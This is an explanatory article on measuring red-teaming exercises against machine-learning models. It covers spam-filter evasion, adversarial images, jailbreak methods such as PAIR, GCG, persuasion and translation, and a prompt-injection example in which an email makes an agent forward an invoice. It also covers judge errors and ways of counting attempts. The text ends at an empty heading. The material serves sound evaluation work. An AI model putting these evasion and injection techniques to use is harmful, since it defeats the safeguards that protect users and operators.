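# Red teaming machine-learning models: measuring attack attempts, sensitivity to input changes and the attacker knowledge required

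## What a measured red-teaming exercise tries to find out

Red teaming a machine-learning model means attacking it as an adversary would, to find out how it fails. A tester may alter a photograph until an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) gives it the wrong label. Another may reword a forbidden request until a chat model answers it, or plant instructions in an email and wait for an agent (a model that can use tools, such as a mailbox or a browser) to act on them.

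One of the two purposes of red teaming is to find examples of failure, and a single success is enough for that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions researchers who got past the email protection of the company Proofpoint by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real system. A weakness like that needs fixing whatever the attack's success rate. This kind of red teaming suits developers looking for weaknesses to fix and outside researchers who report weaknesses to them.

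The other purpose is to produce a number for comparisons, such as choosing between two spam filters, deciding whether a defence is worth its cost, or checking whether a new model is harder to attack than the old one. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested agents on 847 attack scenarios and found that a set of defences cut the average attack success rate, roughly the share of attacks that worked, from 53.7% to 12.4%. A list of successful attacks could not support that comparison because it leaves out the failures, so a reader can't tell whether a hundred successes came from two hundred attempts or two million.

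In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) reviewed earlier attacks on spam filters, biometric systems and network monitors. They found that researchers had aimed either to point out an unknown vulnerability or to evaluate security against a known attack. Most had devised a procedure for one classifier in one application, which made it hard for others to reuse.

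### Three quantities

A success rate on its own doesn't show how many tries the attacker got, how much of the input the attacker could change, or what the attacker knew about the system. A tester can vary and report each of these quantities.

The first question is how many attempts an attack takes. Maloyan describes an attack on a chat model as a search, in which the attacker tries one candidate after another until the model gives out the prohibited information. A model that refuses a request 99 times and answers it on the hundredth will withstand a casual user but not a patient one, so the useful measurement is how success grows with the number of tries.

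For an image classifier, the tester tries to find out how small a change can make it fail. Anyone can cause a failure by painting over the picture, but failing after a change too faint for a person to notice is a different and more worrying weakness. The tester therefore measures the distance between the original image and the altered one.

What an attacker knows matters greatly for an agent that reads email. A stranger can send it a message without seeing how it reacts. A former employee may know its written instructions and the filter that screens its incoming messages. Someone with a copy of the underlying model can practice the attack privately as often as they like. A tester can take each of these roles in turn and record how far each attack gets.

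All three quantities apply to all three systems. For example, the stranger can send the agent one email or a thousand, and may control a whole message or only one line of a quoted reply.

### The vocabulary

Suppose the tester wants the email agent to forward an invoice to an outside address. This is the *goal*, one thing the attacker wants the model to do. The tester sends an email, the agent processes it, and a *judge* decides whether the agent forwarded the invoice. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule (did a message go to that address?) or another model. A complete try, ending in the judge's verdict, is one *attempt*. A *query* is a single call to the target model. One attempt may use many queries, for instance if the tester tries forty drafts on the agent before settling on the version that counts, so a report that gives "forty queries" and one that gives "one attempt" may describe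 the same test.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer wants it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. In *prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in content that an agent reads on the user's behalf, such as the email with the invoice. Maloyan points out that tools make this worse because they turn a weakness in handling text into a way to trigger actions. Usage varies. NIST's index, for example, lists "indirect prompt injection" separately from "prompt injection", and the email case belongs under the indirect heading.

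The *threat model* describes the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources. Biggio, Fumera and Roli built theirs from goal, knowledge and capability, and divided knowledge into five items an attacker may have: the training data, the features the classifier uses, the type of learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and feedback from the running system. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They list six capabilities for attacking systems that classify or predict. The two that matter most for attacking a finished model are control over its inputs and the ability to send it queries and see the answers. The other four concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and the source code.

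On knowledge, the NIST document distinguishes three kinds of attack.

- *White-box* attacks assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and the settings of the training run. The assumption is strong, and the reason for making it is to test against the worst case.
- *Black-box* attacks assume minimal knowledge or none. The attacker may be able to send queries, as any customer can, which makes these the most practical attacks.
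- *Grey-box* attacks cover the range between. The attacker might know the architecture but lack the parameters.

Sources disagree on where white-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Vassilev and colleagues also count as grey-box an attacker who has the model and its parameters but lacks the training data. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, call full access to the target model white-box. The difference matters for models that anyone can download, since their makers often keep the training data private. A person with such a model can compute its gradients, which show how the output shifts with each small change to the input, and the strongest attacks on images rely on gradients. The looser definition, under which white-box access means having the weights and being able to compute gradients, is therefore more useful for measurement.

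### Where the measurements came from

Spam filters supplied the first practical setting. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that earlier work gave the spammer perfect knowledge of the filter, which real spammers rarely have. They asked instead how many queries a spammer would need to find a cheap way through. In their set-up the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, may send any further message to see what happens, and pays a cost $a(x)$ for using message $x$, for example one unit per word changed from the ideal sales pitch. If $c(x)=0$ means that the filter $c$ lets $x$ through, the cheapest possible evasion costs

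$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x).$$

The attacker succeeds by finding a message whose cost is within a fixed factor of this minimum. A filter counts as easy to evade if the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with problem size.

For linear filters, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, if all changes count equally. Their algorithm starts from the legitimate message and moves it towards the sales pitch. At each step it undoes one change or replaces two changes with a new one, and keeps the result if the filter still passes it. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, which would be hard. The same paper proves that just deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that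 no efficient solution is known. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the query results to a wider family of classifiers, those whose blocked or permitted region is convex.

Lowd and Meek also ran the attack on filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, repeating it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. Against a naive Bayes filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, successful runs changed a median of 23 words and used a median of about 261,000 queries. These medians exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs in which the attacker never got past the opening step.

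Biggio, Fumera and Roli fixed the attacker's knowledge at its maximum, let the attacker change up to $n_{\max}$ words in each spam message, and plotted the filter's performance as $n_{\max}$ rose. At zero changes the curve shows the ordinary test score, and a steeper fall from there means a weaker filter. They compared eight filters, using two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes each. Without an attack the two methods performed almost alike, so ordinary scores gave a designer little reason to prefer either. Under attack the scores dropped to zero between 30 and 50 changed words, depending on the filter, which means that every spam message in the test got through.

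Biggio, Corona and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). One attacker had the trained classifier, while the other knew only its type and features and had to collect similar data, train a substitute and attack that. They tested both attackers on software that detects malicious PDF files. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, although the experiment changed only the numbers describing each file and never produced a working PDF. Both attackers were highly successful against support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, with as few as five modifications, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, so keeping the trained model secret gave the defender very little protection.

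In the same year the problem reached deep neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel in its legal range. They could only find approximate solutions, but for every image and network they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered images *adversarial examples*. On handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits barely readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Testing only with random noise would therefore have made the classifier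 seem robust.

Accounts of the discovery of adversarial examples start at different points. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attributes the first empirical observation to Szegedy and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to theoretical work from 1988 and to the spam-filter papers, and say the two groups of 2013 discovered the gradient method independently.

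### How the three quantities trade off

A second paper by Lowd and Meek (2005), *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, gives a small, clear example in which a spammer adds innocent words to a message until it passes the filter. With no access to the filter, the spammer can at best choose words that are common in public text and rare in spam. A spammer who can send test messages can take a message that the filter only just blocks and see which added words get it through. With many more test messages, the spammer can also work out which of those words count most. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both linear.

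| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Tests for words that help | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Tests for the words that help most | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The table shows that a spammer who can query the filter can get by with a smaller change to the message, while one who can add 112 words needs no feedback from the filter. The top row somewhat understates how many words a spammer without access would need, because it reports the best of four public text collections for each filter, and the best collection for naive Bayes was the worst for maximum entropy. A spammer with no access would not know which collection to pick, and the wrong choice raises the figures to 257 and 735 words.

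The table also shows that which filter is safer depends on how many queries the spammer can make, so a comparison that omits this number can mislead. With no queries, the naive Bayes filter looks weaker because fewer words defeat it, but the order reverses once the spammer can query the filters.

An attacker who knows the model's weights doesn't need queries. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek used the filter's own weights to compute the evasion that required the fewest word changes. Against naive Bayes with the full dictionary, the median evasion found by queries alone required about 14% more changes than that minimum. For that filter, having the weights therefore saved the attacker about 261,000 queries and a few word changes. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, gives the general reason, which is that an attacker who knows more can estimate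 the classifier more reliably and needs fewer changes to each sample.

Images follow a similar pattern, though the evidence is less clear. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, with an average change of 0.065, and a smaller network misread 20.3% of them. With access to the smaller network itself, a change of 0.058 was enough to make it misread every digit. Digits altered to fool a simple linear classifier, with a change of 0.14, fooled the smaller network 48.1% of the time. The larger change probably made up for some of the missing knowledge, but the source model also differed, so the two effects are hard to separate.

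An attacker can't always make up for knowing less by changing the input more. Lowd and Meek also tried adding random dictionary words, but these made a message look *more* like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding more random words would not have helped. The number of queries an attack needs also changes over time. By 2025, black-box attacks on classifiers typically needed fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. How many queries are reasonable depends on the attacker. Lowd and Meek note that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for a spammer with ten million emails to deliver, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only a thousand accounts.

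## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Before sending any attack, a tester has to choose the goals, write down what counts as reaching one, and find a judge that can apply that rule to every response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often rush these steps and then compare attack success rates (ASRs) that don't measure the same thing. They propose a three-part threat model, $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$.

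- The success criterion $s$ gives 1 to a response that counts as undesirable for a given request, and 0 to any other.
- The distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ covers the requests the tester cares about and how common each kind is.
- The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The true success rate, $\alpha$, is the probability that a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, attacked under $\mathcal{C}$, gets a response that meets $s$. Testers cannot observe $\alpha$ directly, so they estimate it by measuring the ASR on a finite list of goals, with a judge deciding whether each response meets $s$. The estimate can be wrong because the list does not represent $\mathcal{D}$ or because the judge makes mistakes, and a longer list of the same kind fixes neither problem.

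The criterion has to be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a model failure. Any two people would apply that rule the same way, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

### Choosing the goals

Some lists of "harmful" requests contain requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of major AI companies. Even with no attack, the reported success rates ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. One request in the adult-content category asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the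 policies.

They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Most asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, without giving the details it would need. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, despite OpenAI's ban. Given these requests, that rate is weak evidence that the models broke the ban.

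Another problem with comparing categories is that nobody has matched their requests for difficulty. A model may appear weaker on one subject only because the questions about it were easier to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the comparison makes sense if each set of requests reflects what people actually ask a deployed system.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI test the safeguards of commercial models against requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Two outside experts rated whether each of 180 technical goals was scientifically reasonable, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether an attacker could make it sound innocent without changing its content. The last test removes goals that are harmful only because of a stated purpose. For example, a question about getting a gun to attack a crowd becomes an ordinary question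 about getting a gun once the asker leaves out the attack.

The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap. Timm and colleagues therefore sent the goals to the models without a jailbreak, and found that the models refused almost all of those in the two disputed fields. Any tester can run this check. If a model answers a request without a jailbreak, its answer to the same request with one isn't evidence that the attack worked.

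### Writing the criterion

Success can mean that the model's response breaks a policy, that it isn't a refusal, that it gives useful help towards a forbidden goal, or that someone has shown that the task was completed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues list these four meanings in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) and point out that the right one depends on the harm. An abusive message is harmful in itself, but instructions may have to be correct before they help anyone.

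Timm and colleagues count a response as a success only if it gives specific, actionable guidance and stays on the attacker's original goal. For technical goals, it must also state details that an expert could check, although the researchers don't check whether those details are right. Opening with an apology or "Sure" doesn't change whether a response counts as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, uses a looser rule. Its labellers scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. Level 3 includes incomplete instructions with heavy caveats, so a vague, partial answer could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other, even if both judges applied their rules correctly.

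### When judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 forbidden requests, and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5 as successes. The third judge, a general model called Qwen3-30B, applies the rubric from the earlier StrongREJECT benchmark, which gives refusals zero and scores other responses by how specific and convincing they are.

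The table averages their results over the three models, so each figure is a share of 150 pairs of a goal and a model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR: a second model refines the prompt | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
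| DeepInception: layered fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG: a suffix found with gradients | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN: genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP: persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The attacks had different numbers of attempts, so the table can't be used to rank them fairly, but comparing the results within a row shows the effect of the judge. Translation is the best attack under two judges and the worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, but they are failures if success means useful help.

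Most disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while the rubric judge found a success rate of 37.3%. The classifier may miss harmful material inside a story, the rubric judge may mistake a story for real instructions, or both may be correct under different definitions of success. They may also have scored different responses. When an attack produced several responses, a separate scorer picked one for the classifier, while the rubric judge kept the one it scored highest.

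The low figure for translation may not be the true rate either. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against human labels in this setting, and the same model had helped to build two of the attacks.

Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. A vote among judges might not help, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges were almost unanimous and still regularly disagreed with people. To find out which judge is wrong, a tester needs independent labels for individual responses that apply the written criterion.

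### Checking what an agent did

A program can often judge whether an attack on an agent succeeded, because an agent's actions leave records. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), success in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, depends on the final state of a simulated environment and the list of tool calls. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses true-or-false checks on tool calls and sent emails, joined with AND and OR. For the invoice example, the checks could be that a message went to the outside address AND that it contained the invoice.

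A person or model still has to read free text to judge it. *Beyond Instruction Override* uses a program to extract the relevant field, such as the body of one email, and asks a model the same yes-or-no question about it three times. At least two yes answers count as a yes. The model doesn't receive the rest of the run. The benchmark scores the attack separately from the user's task, since an agent can complete both. A check that crashes counts as false, so a crash can make the benchmark miss a successful attack but not record a false one.

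Programs apply a rule consistently, but someone still has to decide what the rule counts as success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a strict count, which requires the attacker's intended action with the right arguments, and a relaxed count, which also includes failed attempts such as a call to the right tool with incomplete details. *LivePI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using a model to judge whether the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions and, separately, whether the malicious goal was achieved. The judge also receives evidence from automatic checks where available, and is told not to count an attack as successful merely because an injected command appears in an email.

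A score of zero should also be checked. In some trials in *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded, but the logs showed that the agents often put off payments because the details were too vague. The agents may have been cautious about incomplete instructions without noticing any attack.

### How judge errors change the result

Suppose each goal gets one attempt, and a share $\alpha$ of the attempts truly succeed. The judge correctly flags some of these successes, and that fraction is its true positive rate (TPR). Of the remaining $1-\alpha$, which fail, it wrongly flags a fraction called the false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two groups gives the ASR that the tester should expect to see:

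$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both have $\alpha=0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet system A scores 0.46 and system B scores 0.60. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A, and 0.90 and 0.30 on B:

$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46,\qquad 0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60.$$

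On A, the judge misses more real successes, and on B it counts more failed attacks as successes. Its accuracy is the same on both because accuracy depends on the total number of errors, but the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the difference between the two kinds of error.

The size and direction of the bias also depend on the true rate $\alpha$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw score is too high when $\alpha$ is below $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{TPR})$ and too low when it is above. With system B's error rates, the crossover is at 0.75, and a system that never failed would still score 0.30. A judge like this therefore overstates the failure rate most for the safest models.

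Someone who knows the two rates can solve the equation for $\alpha$. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

It gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. In practice the tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. For $n$ judged responses, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, the variance is approximately

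$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

The correction breaks down when the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures, because the denominator, TPR minus FPR, is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates are greatly magnified. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example from outside red teaming. When Mistral Large judged another model's answers to biology questions, TPR minus FPR was only 0.094, and its confidence interval included zero, so it was unclear whether TPR exceeded FPR, as the formula requires.

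The correction can also produce an impossible negative rate, which happens when the measured ASR is below the estimated FPR. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, one estimate of the judge's error rate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. That is reasonable when the true rate is probably tiny, but it doesn't fix a bad estimate of the FPR.

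Borrowing error rates from another model is riskier because the result can still look plausible. If a tester corrected system B's score with the error rates measured on system A, the result would be $(0.60-0.16)/0.60\approx0.73$, which is further from the true 0.5 than the uncorrected score. Fiedler found a real comparison of two models in which using the same error rates for both reversed the sign of the difference, and the confidence interval made the wrong result look reliable.

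### False positives grow with attempts

Many exercises give the attacker several attempts and count a goal as reached if any of them succeeds. Every failed attempt is then another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of failures, independently each time, the probability of at least one false success in $k$ failed attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

For $f=0.005$ and $k=200$ this is about 0.63, so a judge that mistakes one failed attempt in 200 for a success would report a success on about 63% of goals even if every attempt failed. Real errors probably cluster on certain goals, which would lower the figure. Even so, an error rate that hardly matters for single attempts can account for most of the reported successes in a long attack. The correction above no longer applies, because it assumes one attempt per goal.

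Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak, and the share of requests counted as successes varied widely between judges. It was 100% with keyword matching, 50% with the rubric judge and about 42% with an informal reading by hand. Some of the responses they inspected were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem with Best-of-N, an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 per request in this study. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after each ASR was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. This adjustment is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed and treats a goal with ten flagged responses the same as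 a goal with one, although the first is more likely to include a real success. When there are few enough flagged responses, it is better to have people read them, because one confirmed success is enough to count the attack on that goal as successful.

### Checking the judge against people

Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a judge when most attacks fail. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. In one set, 73 of the 330 responses are successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5%, but about a third of the responses it flagged as successes were not.

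The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. Its false positive rate was 3.9% on that set and 5.8% on the other, which also includes refusals. At 5.8%, if errors are independent, 50 failed attempts per goal would produce at least one false success on about 95% of goals. Mu notes that each set came from researchers who had also built one of the judges, and JADES is one of those two judges.

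Human labels contain errors as well. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give up a position under pressure, two people labelled the same 30 responses and agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judge. Most disagreements were about whether a model had partly given up its position. Labellers can also repeat the judge's mistakes if they see its verdict first, as in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-using agents, hid the verdicts while people reviewed 100 logs. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were false positives.

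Timm and colleagues give one of the fuller accounts of such a check. Five members of their red team labelled ten responses together, resolved their disagreements and refined the instructions, then labelled 600 more. The judge disagreed with them on 84. The team relabelled those without seeing the original label or the judge's verdict, and decided that the human label had been wrong in 18 cases. The final false positive rate was 2.3%, and the judge missed 23.6% of real successes. Relabelling only the disagreements can only improve the judge's measured accuracy, because cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake are not rechecked.

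The judge missed 11% of real successes in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, which could affect the main results. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if the judge counts it as successful on at least 75% of a subject's goals. If the biology error rate applied to every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology goal would score about 67%, below the threshold. Their random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it found some in every other subject. The judge's errors may explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it, because some jailbreaks passed the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3.

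Error rates also change with the target and the attack. On a sample from *A Coin Flip for Safety* with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so these figures describe difficult cases and don't show how the judge performs on ordinary refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack.

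The tester also has to choose which responses to label. A random sample from each combination of target and attack gives TPR and FPR directly, but may contain few successes. Choosing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, as Timm and colleagues did for the two weaker models, finds more successes, but the tester then has to reweight the results before using them in the correction. For the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they labelled 100 random responses from each and found no real successes, so they could estimate how often the judge raised false alarms on these models but not how many successful attacks it would miss.

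## Counting attempts

Even with a reliable judge, an attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal. Testers count attempts in different units, so the same attack can be 1 attempt in one unit and 250 in another.

### What to count

In the rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the number of attempts depends on the unit counted. In each round, the target model rephrases a forbidden request, answers the new version and checks whether the answer is a refusal. For one goal, the search makes five *restarts* (fresh starts from different points) of up to five rounds each, for a total of up to 25 rounds and 25 answers. The number of queries is higher because the target model also does the rephrasing and checking. If each step takes one call per round, the attack can use 75 queries.

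The table gives the settings for four of their attacks, for a single goal.

| Attack | Restarts | Rounds or steps per restart | Answers generated | Final answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PAIR | 3 | up to 3 | up to 9 | 3 |
| Rewriting | 5 | up to 5 | up to 25 | 5 |
| GCG | 1 | 250 | 1 | 1 |

GCG has the widest spread between possible attempt counts. It uses gradients to propose 512 candidate suffixes in each optimisation step, so 250 steps cover 128,000 candidates, but the model writes only one answer for the judge.

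In most cases, an attempt is any response that could count as reaching the goal, and all other computation is used to make attempts. If the tester considers only final answers, DeepInception and GCG make one attempt per goal, PAIR makes three and rewriting makes five. If a success in any round would count, PAIR makes up to nine and rewriting up to 25.

Attempts in a conversation can also be counted by *turn*, meaning one user message and the model's reply. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests how chat models respond to people who say they plan to treat themselves, using three-turn conversations. It reports the share of unsafe replies at each turn and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. If 10% of replies are unsafe at every turn, between 10% and 30% of conversations could contain an unsafe reply, depending on how often the unsafe replies occur in the same conversations. The study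 also reports how often a model gives an unsafe reply after a safe first one. That rate excludes conversations in which the first reply was unsafe, so each model has its own denominator.

Checking one response several times still counts as one attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the mistake of treating the number of test cases run on a single program as the number of programs when testing code-writing models. Likewise, asking a judge about one answer three times gives three verdicts on one attempt.

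Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tried to fold the number of steps into the success rate itself. They argue that each call to a deployed model gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. A goal reached after $K$ extra calls, out of a maximum of $N$, scores

$$1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

and a goal never reached scores zero. The trouble is that $N$ differs between attacks. Nineteen extra calls cost about 0.2 in an attack with a budget of 20, but only about 0.001 in one with a budget of 250. In their results, PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its success rate on all three models (from 60% to 48% on one of them), which is the largest deduction possible. Every success carried the full penalty, so the score shows nothing about when the successes came. The argument about detection is also weak for GCG, because an attacker can run its steps on a private copy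 of the model, out of the operator's sight.

Counting each unit separately is more useful. Nguyen and colleagues recommend saving every prompt and response in order, noting which search each belongs to, and keeping separate counts of calls to the target, calls to helper models, calls to the judge and gradient computations. The log should also include failed calls and retries. A reader can then recompute the success rate under another counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that saved data from earlier work was rarely detailed enough for this, so they had to run new experiments.

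### Success rates for one attempt and for many

With attempts as the unit, a tester can report three different success rates.

- *Per-attempt ASR* is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- *One-shot ASR* is the share of goals reached when each goal gets a single attempt.
- *ASR@k* is the share of goals reached at least once within $k$ attempts.

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten goals, and 20 of the 100 attempts succeed. The per-attempt ASR is 20%, and so is the expected one-shot ASR, because every goal got the same number of attempts. ASR@10 could be as low as 20%, if two goals account for all the successes, or as high as 100%, if each goal has two successes.

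In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how much success rates vary between attacks. They had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks and ran each one 50 times against another copy of GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while some worked much more often. The average success rate over all attacks approaches the one-shot ASR, so two attack generators with the same one-shot ASR can have very different success rates once the attacker may repeat an attack. However, each repeat uses up a try that could have gone to a new attack. A report should therefore state whether its $k$ attempts repeat one input or use $k$ different ones.

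The names for these rates aren't standard. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used in two ways. In one, a goal counts as a success if any of several jailbreaks reaches it. In the other, the tester computes a separate ASR for each jailbreak and reports the highest. If one jailbreak works on only half of the goals and another on only the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. The second figure is also too optimistic if the tester uses the same goals to pick the best jailbreak and to report its score, because some of that jailbreak's lead may be luck.

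### The formula for independent attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Because the attempts are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 392. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. An attack that looks like a failure in a one-shot test will almost certainly work for someone willing to try a few hundred times.

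The formula holds only if $p$ is the same for every attempt. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, point out that this fails when a chat service uses its earlier answers when regenerating a response, or when an attacker revises the prompt after each refusal. With agents, an attempt can also change the environment for the next one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated trials are interchangeable only if earlier ones leave the outside state unchanged. In the email example, the tester would have to restore the mailbox after each attempt, because otherwise the agent might find the previous malicious message or a reply it had already sent.

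Repeating an attempt is also pointless if the model gives the same answer every time. This should happen when the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is, is set to zero, but in practice the answers may still vary. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

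### Estimating ASR@k

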